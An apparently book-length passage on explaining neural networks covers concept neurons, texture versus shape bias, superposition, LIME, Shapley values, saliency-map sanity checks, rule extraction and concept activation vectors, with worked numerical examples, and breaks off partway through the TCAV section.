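Such units were a minority. Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded consistently to different views of a particular person, building, animal or object. Eight of the 51 responded to two different individuals, or to an individual and an object. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports a more recent count, in which 86 of 314 cells that responded to a single picture also responded to the written name of what it showed. Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not believe that each cell encoded only one thing. They could show each patient only about 90 pictures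 in a session, and finding a match among so few suggested that a cell would also respond to others they had not tried. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* notes that the Jennifer Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

These cells lie in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in forming memories. People who have lost parts of it on both sides of the brain can usually still perceive pictures normally, and the cells do not respond until about 300 milliseconds after a picture appears. They probably register who someone is after other regions have done most of the visual processing. Recognising Jennifer Aniston therefore has a counterpart in single cells, but their activity does not show which features of her face led to the recognition.

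### Skills that people cannot fully describe

Behavioural experiments can test how much of a skill a verbal description captures. Professional chick sexers separate males from females within hours of hatching by looking at a bump about the size of a pinhead. They can sort 1,000 chicks an hour with more than 98 per cent accuracy, yet *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that they often claim to have no idea how they decide. For *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987), Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed a man who had sorted 55 million chicks over 50 years and asked him to circle the important part of some pictures. They compared the circled parts and noticed that the bump was convex in males and flat or concave in females. The man agreed when they showed him a sketch of the difference.

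Biederman and Shiffrar turned this into instructions that took about a minute to read. They described where to look, and explained that a male's bump is round like a ball while a female's is pointed or flat. People with no experience judged 18 pictures, many of rare and difficult cases. Those who then read the instructions improved from 60.5 to 84 per cent correct on a second attempt, while those who tried again without instructions got slightly worse. Five professionals scored 72 per cent on the same pictures, though they normally handle live chicks and can press on the bump to see its shape more clearly.

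The instructions also changed which pictures the novices got wrong. The correlation between their accuracy and the professionals' across the 18 pictures rose from 0.21 to 0.82. This is good evidence that both groups' answers depended on the shape of the bump, but weaker evidence that the professionals applied the rule. None of the professionals remembered seeing such a diagram in training. They had learned by sorting live chicks while an expert checked the results, and they spoke of matching chicks to "types". One had heard there were over 1,000 types for each sex. A novice applying a rule and a professional recalling a type could both fail on a bump with an unclear outline. A professional who says "It was male because the bump was round" may therefore be right about what the answer depended on but wrong about how they reached it.

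For some categories, no short rule works as well as the learned skill. *Human Category Learning* (Ashby and Maddox, 2005) reviews many experiments on this. In a typical one, people see patches of stripes that vary in width and tilt, and learn from feedback which of two categories each patch belongs to. When the categories differ only in width, the rule is easy to put into words. In a harder version, the correct answer depends on a weighted sum of width and tilt, and people can learn to answer accurately without being able to describe how. Ashby and Maddox attribute learning in the two versions to separate brain systems. Other psychologists dispute this, but the weighted sum is hard to put into words either way.

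A false explanation could seem adequate here. Suppose that width and tilt each vary evenly from 0 to 1, and a patch belongs to category A whenever its tilt is greater than its width. If someone says "the steep ones are A", meaning those with a tilt above 0.5, that rule is right 75 per cent of the time. If the same person classifies 95 per cent of patches correctly, they must be using something else as well.

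### Texture, shape and patterns that people cannot see

Image networks can rely more on texture than on shape, though AI researchers long supposed that they recognise objects by building up their shapes from edges. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), using pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They defined *shape bias* as the proportion of answers matching the shape, out of all answers that matched either the shape or the texture. People strongly favoured shape. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), the standard network ResNet-50 favours texture on 70 to 80 per cent of such trials. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors all over a picture.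 Geirhos and colleagues got a ResNet-50 to favour shape by training it on pictures repainted in the styles of random artworks, so the preference for texture isn't due to the network's design alone.

These results raised the possibility that a network had answered "cat" because of the fur when a person would have mentioned the ears. But the test shows which cue a network follows when two conflict, not what it depends on in an ordinary photograph. The test also unfairly favours texture in some ways. The borrowed texture covers the background as well as the object, and *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows examples where it includes parts of the second object's outline. *Visual Anagrams* found that removing the texture from the background raised the measured shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted pictures had, without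 any change to the networks.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one kind of information at a time from ordinary photographs. The network ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy after they smoothed away the texture, but only 28 per cent after they cut each picture into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces. People kept 76 per cent after the same shuffling. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning the outlines of an object's parts.

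Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, reached the opposite conclusion. They argue that shuffling may do more damage than smoothing. They defined damage as 1 − J_altered / J_original, where J is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, calculated from a fixed set of visual measurements of the pictures. At equal levels of damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from distorting shapes, which suggests that the networks relied more on texture.

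Jiang and colleagues also changed how they altered the pictures, so this doesn't settle the matter. They replaced shuffling with a smooth distortion, and Burgert and colleagues' edge-preserving filter with an ordinary blur. Even at one fixed setting, without matching for damage, their convolutional networks kept an average of 68 per cent of their accuracy after blurring and 72 per cent after distortion. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from the new alterations. To make a definite claim that a network relies on texture, researchers need to say what would replace the texture and how much else would change with it.

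Newer networks are less one-sided. In Burgert and colleagues' test, a modern training method raised the accuracy that ResNet-50 kept after shuffling from 28 to 62 per cent. Jiang and colleagues found that vision transformers, which can compare distant parts of a picture directly, kept about 84 per cent after either blurring or distortion. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports that models combining vision and language seem to lean towards shape by default, and that asking them about texture only partly changes this. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) finds that models trained to generate pictures also lean towards shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports the same for networks whose training imitates the development of human sight. A strong preference for texture now seems to result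 from particular training methods rather than being a general property of networks.

Besides visible patterns such as texture, networks use patterns that people cannot see, as Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). Researchers already knew that tiny, carefully chosen changes to a picture could make a network give a wrong answer, and many regarded this as a malfunction. Ilyas and colleagues took small photographs of animals and vehicles, changed each one imperceptibly so that a network gave it a different label, and then treated that label as correct. To a person, the pictures simply looked mislabelled, such as a dog marked "frog". The researchers then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. It got 63 per cent right, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

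The visible contents of the training pictures were unrelated to their labels, so the new network must have learned from the invisible changes. Those changes therefore contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of frogs. Ilyas and colleagues define such patterns mathematically. For a choice between two labels, written y = +1 and y = −1, a measurement f(x) of a picture x is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. A useful measurement is fragile if that average is no longer positive when an opponent can make the worst possible small change to each picture. An explanation of "frog" that mentions only bulging eyes and green skin leaves out any fragile patterns the network used, which people have no words for.

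Later research suggests that these patterns are less universal than the original experiment implied. Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), found that the patterns were of little use to networks trained in other ways, for example by filling in hidden parts of pictures. Training networks to resist such changes has not removed the weakness. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reported in 2024 that the best network they had trained this way still got only about 74 per cent of small photographs right under attack. They estimated that people would get about 90 per cent right, rather than all of them, because some attacks visibly changed what the picture showed.

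### Units that respond to unrelated things

Even when everything a network responds to is visible, a single unit may respond to several different things. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues found a unit in InceptionV1, an image network from Google, that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Calling it a cat detector would be wrong whenever it responded to a car. Brain cells can be similarly hard to label. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2026), Karantzas, Franke and colleagues found many cells in macaque visual cortex that fire more than usual for one visual feature and less than usual for a quite different one.

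One proposed reason is that a network needs to represent more things than it has units. It can do so by representing each thing as a *direction*, a particular pattern of activity across a layer, instead of giving it its own unit. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) by training very small networks to compress a long list of numbers into a few units and then reconstruct it. The networks kept only the most important numbers when most were usually above zero, but when most were usually zero they stored more numbers than they had units, which is known as *superposition*. With two units, for instance, a network could store five numbers as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

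The table gives an example of such an arrangement, in which each row is the pattern that one object produces in the two units.

| Object | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Car | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Bridge | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Clock | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Spoon | 0.31 | −0.95 |

Unit 1's activity rises for cats, cars and spoons, so the unit seems to have three unrelated meanings when examined alone. The next layer can still distinguish the objects. To detect a car, it multiplies the two units' activities by 0.31 and 0.95, adds the products, subtracts 0.31 and replaces any negative result with 0. A car on its own gives 0.69, and any of the other objects on its own gives 0.

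The arrangement fails when certain objects appear together. A cat and a bridge produce the combined pattern (0.19, 0.59). The car detector then gives about 0.31, while the cat and bridge detectors both give 0. The network would detect a car and miss the two objects that are there. Superposition works because most things are absent from most pictures, so such clashes are rare. Layers with hundreds of units can also fit a great many directions that are almost at right angles to each other, which makes the interference much weaker than in this example.

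Mixed responses can have causes other than superposition. Chang and Tsao recorded 205 cells and described faces with 50 numbers, so a shortage of cells cannot explain why each cell combined several dimensions. Whatever the cause, it is a mistake to look for one unit per word. Researchers who study language models now usually look for directions instead, often with a tool called a sparse autoencoder.

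### Detectors that match a word

InceptionV1 also contains some of the best evidence that single units can have simple meanings. Olah and colleagues describe a group of units in an early layer that each respond to curves at a particular angle, in both photographs and artificial drawings. As the researchers rotated a curve, one unit's response faded while the next one's grew. Each unit responded this way because it had positive weights from lower units that detected short lines along its preferred curve, and negative weights from units that detected lines running across it. When the researchers wrote weights by hand in the same pattern, the resulting units behaved much like the trained ones.

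Higher in the network, the researchers found units that responded to dogs' heads. One set responded to heads facing left and another to heads facing right, and each set suppressed the other. A later layer combined the two, producing units that responded to a dog's head facing either way. In this case, a human-style explanation describes both what the units respond to and the steps that produce the response. The researchers obtained it by reading the network's weights rather than guessing what a dog detector should contain.

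The same study also shows that a concept can have its own unit in one layer but not in the next. One unit detected cars by responding to windows above and wheels below. In the next layer, the network spread this information across several units that mainly responded to dogs, so no single unit in that layer could accurately be labelled "car".

Networks trained on faces have units with simple meanings too. *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) reports units that responded selectively to particular people's faces. Manipulating the network showed that these units mattered for recognition. Together, the units could also distinguish faces the network had not been trained on.

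Agreement between networks and brains is less direct evidence. Jiang and colleagues used the activations of image networks to predict brain scans of eight people looking at photographs. When the researchers blurred or distorted the pictures shown to the networks, predictions from transformers worsened less than those from convolutional networks. But this method can use any weighted mixture of a network's units to predict activity at a point in the brain, so a good prediction shows that the network and the brain hold some of the same information without showing that a single unit and a single cell mean the same thing. Higgins and colleagues matched single units to single cells, which is stronger evidence for shared meanings, but they covered only faces. *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network* used a similar model to study human brains.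 The model's dimensions did not seem to capture details such as the position and size of the eyes or nose, though this may be a limitation of the model or its training pictures.

### Which claims about content can be true

The claim "this unit stands for dogs' heads" is true of some units. To establish it, researchers have to test the unit on unrelated things as well as on dogs. A unit may respond to cars, for example, even if the pictures that excite it most all show cats. Researchers also have to specify the layer and, in a brain, the time of the response.

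A network can have a direction for close-set eyes even if no single unit stands for them. Claims about directions apply more widely than claims about units, but they are also easier to make on weak evidence. If a layer's activity changes steadily with the spacing of the eyes, researchers can find weights that recover the spacing from that activity, whether or not the network ever does so. They could do the same for the width of the forehead and for countless combinations of features that nobody would think to name. Researchers still need an intervention to show that the network uses the direction.

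The least likely claim is that a few named features are everything the network used. A network may have a good detector for dogs' heads and still use the texture of the fur, the background, or patterns too faint for people to see. The head may therefore be part of the reason the network labelled an image "dog" without being the whole reason.

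## Feature scores, simple stand-in models and extracted rules

Researchers have developed ways to explain a network's decisions without the hard work of finding internal components such as a detector for dogs' heads. Most of these methods change the input many times, record how the output changes, and summarize the results as a short list of scored features or a few rules. They work on almost any network. The explanations are all post-hoc, and people often infer more from them than the methods can establish.

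### A simple model fitted around one input

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME explains one decision at a time by fitting a *surrogate*, a simpler model that approximates the network and that people read instead.

To explain the label on a picture, LIME first divides the picture into patches of similar, neighbouring pixels. It makes many copies, greys out a random selection of patches in each, and records the network's score for the label on every copy. It then looks for a weighted sum that predicts these scores from the patches that remain visible:

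g(z′) = w₁z′₁ + w₂z′₂ + ...

Here z′ᵢ is 1 if patch i is visible and 0 if it is grey, and wᵢ is the patch's weight. If f(z) is the network's score for a copy z, LIME chooses the weights that minimize the sum of π(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))² over the copies. The factor π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) makes copies that resemble the original count for more, where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ controls how quickly its importance falls with distance. LIME also limits how many patches can have a nonzero weight, for example to ten, and the patches with the largest weights form the explanation.

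Ribeiro and colleagues checked LIME on classifiers simple enough for people to see which words they used. The classifiers judged book and DVD reviews, using at most ten words from each. On average, LIME's lists included over 90 per cent of those words. This is good evidence that LIME works for simple classifiers that take words as input. The same check isn't possible for a deep network, because nobody has a list of the features it uses.

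LIME can still expose a bad classifier. One program sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy, but LIME gave high weights to irrelevant words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, almost all of them about atheism. A program that depended on such words should do badly on text without them, and this one got only 57 per cent right on a new collection of websites. A version trained without many of those words got 69 per cent right.

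In another test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to answer "wolf" for any image with snow or a light background. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten of its answers, 10 trusted it and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

LIME can only report features that someone has listed for it. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". Greying out patches can't reveal that the model relies on the sepia tone, because the colour affects the whole picture. The weighted sum may also fit the model badly, even close to the original input, though users can measure how badly. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that the random choice of copies adds some uncertainty too.

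### Sharing a score among features

A single weight per feature is hard to interpret when features work together. The table gives the "dog" scores of two imaginary networks for four versions of a picture.

| Visible features | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Ears alone | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Nose alone | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Ears and nose | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Network B simply adds 0.5 for the ears and 0.4 for the nose. Network A gives a high score only when both are visible.

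*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. To calculate them for a picture, you reveal the features one at a time, note how much each one raises the score, and average the results over every order. In network A, the ears add 0.2 if they are revealed first and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 if they are revealed second, which averages 0.5. The nose adds 0.1 if it is first and 0.7 if it is second, which averages 0.4. In network B, the ears always add 0.5 and the nose always adds 0.4, so both networks have the same Shapley values.

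The feature scores therefore don't show the joint effect. Someone who reads 0.4 as the nose's contribution would expect covering the nose to lower the network's output from 0.9 to 0.5. That is right for network B, but network A's output would fall to 0.2.

LIME has a similar problem. If it counts all four versions equally and its weighted sum includes a constant, it also gives network A weights of 0.5 and 0.4. But the sum is then off by 0.15 on all four of the network's scores, which shows the user that a simple sum does not fit. If LIME almost ignores the version with nothing visible, because it least resembles the original, the weights become 0.8 and 0.7. Both pairs of weights summarize network A correctly, but they cover different ranges of pictures.

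*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced the widely used method SHAP, argues for Shapley values by showing that only they meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the output, a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that this result holds only after someone has decided what it means to remove a feature.

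That decision can change which feature ranks highest. Suppose that covering the ears with painted fur instead of a grey square raises network A's score for the nose alone from 0.1 to 0.4, and that the other three scores stay the same. The Shapley values become 0.35 for the ears and 0.55 for the nose, so the nose now seems more important than the ears, even though the network hasn't changed.

### Effects of features in combination

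Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University uses a formula that brings out the joint effect. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, define the *interaction* of a set S of features as

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), summed over every subset T of S

Here v(T) is the network's score when only the features in T are visible, and |S| and |T| are the numbers of features in S and T. For network A, the ears alone give 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 and the nose alone gives 0.1. The pair gives 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.6, an effect that appears only when both are visible. For network B, the ears give 0.5, the nose gives 0.4 and the pair gives 0.

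Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), from the same group, point out in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* that Shapley values divide each interaction equally among its members. Network A's 0.6 splits into 0.3 for the ears and 0.3 for the nose, bringing their totals to 0.5 and 0.4. You can also get the network's exact score for any masked version of the input by adding up the interactions among the features that are still visible.

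Ten features have 1,024 possible combinations, and an explanation that listed them all would be useless. The group's main finding is that few combinations matter. Ren and colleagues took 1,000 sentences, chose ten words from each, and calculated the interactions between them in three language models. They counted an interaction as strong if its effect was more than 5 per cent of the largest one. The models averaged about 30 to 50 strong interactions per sentence, though the number varied widely. Li and Zhang found about 20 to 80 per input in smaller networks trained on tables, images and three-dimensional shapes.

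The strong interactions were also fairly stable. When Li and Zhang trained two networks for the same task, the second shared between 50 and 95 per cent of the first one's strong interactions, depending on the threshold for counting an interaction as strong. Randomly chosen sets of the same size overlapped by less than 5 per cent. Within a category, the same interaction usually pushed the score in the same direction for different inputs.

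The group calls these interactions "symbolic concepts" that the network encodes. Their exact match with the network's scores is not evidence that the network encodes them, because the formula works for any function. If you filled a table with 1,024 random numbers, one for each combination of ten features, the interactions computed from it would reproduce it exactly. Li and Zhang themselves raise the concern that the interactions might be only a mathematical transformation.

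However, random numbers would not produce a short list of strong interactions, so sparsity is a real discovery about trained networks. Ren and colleagues also proved that the list must be fairly short under three conditions: no interaction involves more than a certain number of features, the average score rises as more features become visible, and it doesn't drop too steeply as features disappear. Between 85 and 90 per cent of the sentences met the second condition, depending on the model. For the language models, the proven upper limit averaged about 180 to 290 strong interactions, several times the actual number.

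Some simple behaviour does not look sparse in this system. Suppose a network answers "sky" if at least one of ten patches is blue. That rule takes a few words to state, but the formula breaks it into 1,023 interactions of equal strength, because it describes everything through features that must appear together. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this problem with "or" rules, and the group has a way to separate them out. Schnake, Rezaei Jafaria and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Symbolic XAI*, score a wider range of logical formulas and search automatically for the ones that best summarise a model's behaviour. There may still be no short list to find when a task depends on every feature at once, such as deciding whether a row of digits contains an odd number of 1s.

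The results also depend on how researchers mask the features. Li and Zhang replaced most features with their average value, but used zero for handwritten digits and the centre of the object for three-dimensional shapes. In the painted-fur example, a different mask could reduce network A's joint effect from 0.6 to 0.3.

The label "symbolic concept" suggests a claim about content that these experiments do not support. In the motorbike examples, the network's score rose when the light, the front wheel and the middle of the frame were all present. But people had marked and named those parts while preparing the dataset, and the researchers never looked for an internal state that stood for the combination. Ren and colleagues attribute sparsity to the task rather than to the network's design. Two networks could therefore share an interaction because they had learned the same task, even if they computed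 the answer in different ways.

### Saliency maps

A *saliency map* gives every pixel a score and displays the scores as a picture. The simplest kind shows the *gradient*, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel became very slightly brighter or darker. This method doesn't require choosing how to mask pixels, but its scores apply only to very small changes.

*Integrated Gradients* is meant to cover larger changes. It starts from a blank picture, moves towards the real one in small steps, and averages each pixel's gradient along the way. It then multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel's real and blank values. Suppose ears and nose could fade in gradually, with e and n running from 0 to 1, and network A's score was 0.2e + 0.1n + 0.6en. The plain gradient at the full picture would be 0.8 for the ears and 0.7 for the nose. Integrated Gradients would give 0.5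 and 0.4, the same as the Shapley values.

Saliency maps can show which part of a picture a network is sensitive to while leaving out the most important information, which is what the network does with that part. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, gives an example in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). A map of the evidence that a photograph showed a Siberian husky was nearly identical to a map of the evidence that it showed a flute. Anyone who saw only the map for the correct label, husky, could easily have thought that it explained the answer.

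### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

If an explanation describes what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is erased. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing the weights of a trained image network with random ones, layer by layer from the top down, and making new saliency maps after each step. Gradient maps changed, as did those from Grad-CAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while calculating gradients, stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random.

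After the researchers randomised several groups of layers, the Integrated Gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, but its positive and negative scores no longer matched those in the original map. The outline remains partly because the method multiplies gradients by the picture, so the picture's shapes show through. Adebayo and colleagues also found that some maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained network.

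A second test used networks trained on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, so its map would have looked reasonable to someone who didn't know the labels were meaningless.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of the weight test depend on the pictures. In tasks designed so that only one of the two objects in each picture determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave visibly different maps for a random network. A method that fails on one set of pictures may therefore work on another. Passing the test doesn't prove that a method is accurate either, since its maps could change with the weights and still highlight the wrong things.

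The problem extends beyond saliency maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found activity that seemed related to the people's emotions. The researchers had made so many comparisons that some were bound to look meaningful by chance, and they hadn't corrected for this.

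The 2025 paper repeated the demonstration by running 300 sentences from film reviews through a version of the language model BERT with entirely random weights. Several patterns in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier could predict this from the activations with some success. The model had learned nothing about reviews, but a random network still turns different words into different numbers, and a classifier can learn from those numbers.

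Correcting for the number of comparisons would remove the false correlations. More broadly, the paper recommends running every analysis on randomised networks as well, and trusting a finding only if it is clearly stronger in the trained one. Twenty random copies are enough for a basic test, because a trained network with nothing special about it would beat all 20 by chance less than 5 per cent of the time.

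This check can't deal with a more serious problem that the paper identifies: several incompatible explanations may fit the same observations. With networks A and B, for example, someone who knew only the scores 0.5 and 0.4 could not tell whether the ears and nose had separate effects or a joint one, however well trained the networks were.

### Using scores to predict the effect of a change

People often use feature scores to work out what would happen if the input were different. Someone refused a loan may want to know whether a higher income would help, and a doctor may want to know whether a system that reads X-rays is responding to a watermark. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) showed that Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can be useless for this.

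Their theorem covers methods with two properties. A *complete* method gives scores that add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output for some comparison inputs. A *linear* method scores each feature by its own effect alone when the model adds up separate effects. Both properties sound desirable, and Shapley values and Integrated Gradients have both.

Suppose a bank's model looks only at income and gives an applicant a score of 0.7, when the average is 0.5. Completeness then requires income to get a feature score of +0.2. This number compares the applicant's score with the average, so it doesn't show whether a slightly higher income would raise the applicant's chances, lower them or make no difference.

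Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this holds much more generally. If the range of possible models is wide enough, as it easily is for neural networks, then for any behaviour near the input and any score for a feature, some model has both. Without further knowledge of the model, someone who sees only the score can't be sure of predicting that behaviour better than a random guess would.

A feature with a Shapley value of zero can still affect a network's output. Suppose a third network scores 0.3 for the nose alone, 0.8 for the ears alone and 0.5 for both. The nose raises the score by 0.3 if it is added first and lowers it by 0.3 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is zero. Yet covering the nose when both are visible would raise the score from 0.5 to 0.8. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that mistakenly treated Shapley values close to zero as a sign that an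 eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's results.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so the scores might work better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, then used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was especially sensitive to that feature. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. The researchers treated each pixel as a separate feature, so the image results are weaker evidence about explanations that name ears or noses.

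The theorem has exceptions. All of the methods give the right answer for a model that is a weighted sum, and plain gradients are reliable for small enough changes. Making the change and running the model again also works. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that, for a watermark covering ten pixels, about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful effect over 90 per cent of the time without false alarms, if the model's output could not change too abruptly.

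Shapley values correctly report an average over masked inputs, but problems arise when people use that average to answer a different question. *Confronting the Faithfulness Challenge with Post-hoc Model Explanations*, a talk at a machine learning conference, calls a score faithful only if it indicates how much the output changes when someone removes the feature. By that definition, the nose's score of 0.4 is faithful for network B and unfaithful for network A.

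### Rules and trees extracted from a network

Rules can express joint effects that a list of feature scores leaves out. Suppose a picture counts as a dog whenever its dog score is above 0.45. Network A then follows the rule "dog if it has ears and a nose", and network B follows "dog if it has ears". These rules distinguish the two networks even though their Shapley values are identical, but the rules don't show how high the dog scores were.

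*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) describes TREPAN, an early method for extracting such rules. TREPAN builds a *decision tree*, a series of questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a label. It runs the network on a set of examples and finds the question that best separates those the network labeled differently. It then does the same within each branch. Few examples are left after several questions, so TREPAN generates new ones and uses the network to label them. Craven and Shavlik reported that the trees were easy to understand and agreed closely with the networks.

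Researchers still use this approach. In *Symbols and Neurons* (2026), Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano reviewed 273 studies that combined deep learning with rules, logic or similar forms of explanation. In 79 of them, researchers extracted the explanation from an already trained network. Trees and sets of rules were the most common results. Researchers evaluated them in many ways and rarely tested them on people.

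The usual measure of an extracted tree is its *fidelity*, the proportion of inputs on which it agrees with the network. A tree with high fidelity may still use different features from the network. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history, and that COMPAS may use only those. If so, a surrogate could match the system's output well and still explain a prediction with "because they are black" when COMPAS had not used race.

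ProPublica's data could not settle the question. A direct test would be to change the defendant's recorded race, leave everything else the same and run the system again. LIME and TREPAN can partly avoid ProPublica's problem because they can create inputs in which features that usually occur together appear separately. But some of those inputs may be unlike anything in the network's training data.

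### Whether a surrogate can be faithful

Rudin also argues that surrogates in general "must be wrong". If a surrogate always agreed with the network, people could use it instead of the network, and if it doesn't always agree, it is wrong some of the time. A surrogate that agrees on 90 per cent of inputs gives a bad explanation for the other 10 per cent, and the person affected by a decision may not know which group their case falls in.

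The argument is strong against a surrogate that is claimed to cover every input, and mathematical results support it. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) reports proofs that, for most non-trivial models, finding an explanation that is both easy to interpret and an exact match for the model would take an impractical amount of computation.

A surrogate doesn't have to cover every input. Ribeiro and colleagues accepted from the start that a completely faithful explanation would usually have to be a complete description of the model, so they asked only that LIME match the model near the input being explained. A surrogate that is accurate for one loan applicant and others like them could be entirely correct about that applicant, even though it couldn't replace the bank's model. Users can also check how well it agrees with the model for those applicants, instead of relying on an average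 over all inputs.

However, local agreement is an adequate reply to Rudin's point about race only when the examples vary the relevant features separately. If those features always change together, a surrogate can match the network's output near one defendant and still rely on the wrong one.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, defends surrogates on different grounds, noting that scientists often use deliberately inaccurate models. But it is hard to separate useful simplifications from deceptive explanations. A weighted sum that ignores a weak interaction is a reasonable simplification, but one that leaves out network A's joint effect would mislead anyone who wanted to know what would happen if the nose were covered.

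Rudin recommends using a model that people can read directly. Three short rules about age and past crimes predicted new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin argues that simple models usually do about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful facts like these. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains for photographs, so people will still need explanations of networks they can't read.

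### When a claim about dependence holds

Suppose two networks give the same output for every possible input, but only one has an internal detector for ears. They will have the same Shapley values, interactions and gradients, and LIME and TREPAN will give the same results for both, apart from random variation. None of these methods can therefore show that a network has an ear detector, or that it detected the ears before it answered. To show either, researchers need to examine the network's activations, as they do when they look for named concepts inside it.

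These methods can support claims about what a score depends on if the claim specifies a change to the input, such as covering the dog's nose with a grey square. Running the network once on the altered image can confirm that this change lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.2, but not that a dog with a different nose would also get a low score.

A list of scores is reliable for predicting the effects of new changes if the features act mostly separately, or if the list includes their joint effects. Researchers can check this by predicting the network's output for altered inputs that they did not use to calculate the scores. With only a few features, they can test every combination, which takes four pictures for the ears and nose but 1,024 for ten features.

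Even a thorough test covers only the features somebody thought to include. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study named the knit of the stockings as a reason for their choice and never considered where the stockings lay on the table. Similarly, a list of image patches can't include the sepia tint that made a network answer "retro", however accurate the patch scores are.

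## Explanations in terms of named concepts

To find out whether a network has an internal state for stripes, researchers have to connect the word "stripes" to the network's activations. They can look for the concept in a trained network, or they can train a new network to predict the concept as a step toward its answer.

### A direction for "striped"

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that lets users define a concept by giving examples. To test whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" score, a user collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations at one layer. A simple classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets of activations. The *concept activation vector* is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing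 towards the striped side. The network needs no retraining, and "striped" need not be one of its labels.

The next step, called TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), measures how the zebra score changes along that direction. Let a be the layer's activation for a picture x, h(a) the zebra score that the later layers compute from it, and v the concept activation vector, scaled to length 1. The sensitivity of the score to stripes is

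S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a)·v

where ∇h(a) lists how fast the score rises with each unit's activity. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. If 90 zebra pictures out of 100 have a positive sensitivity, the score is 0.9, whether the effect on each picture is large or tiny.

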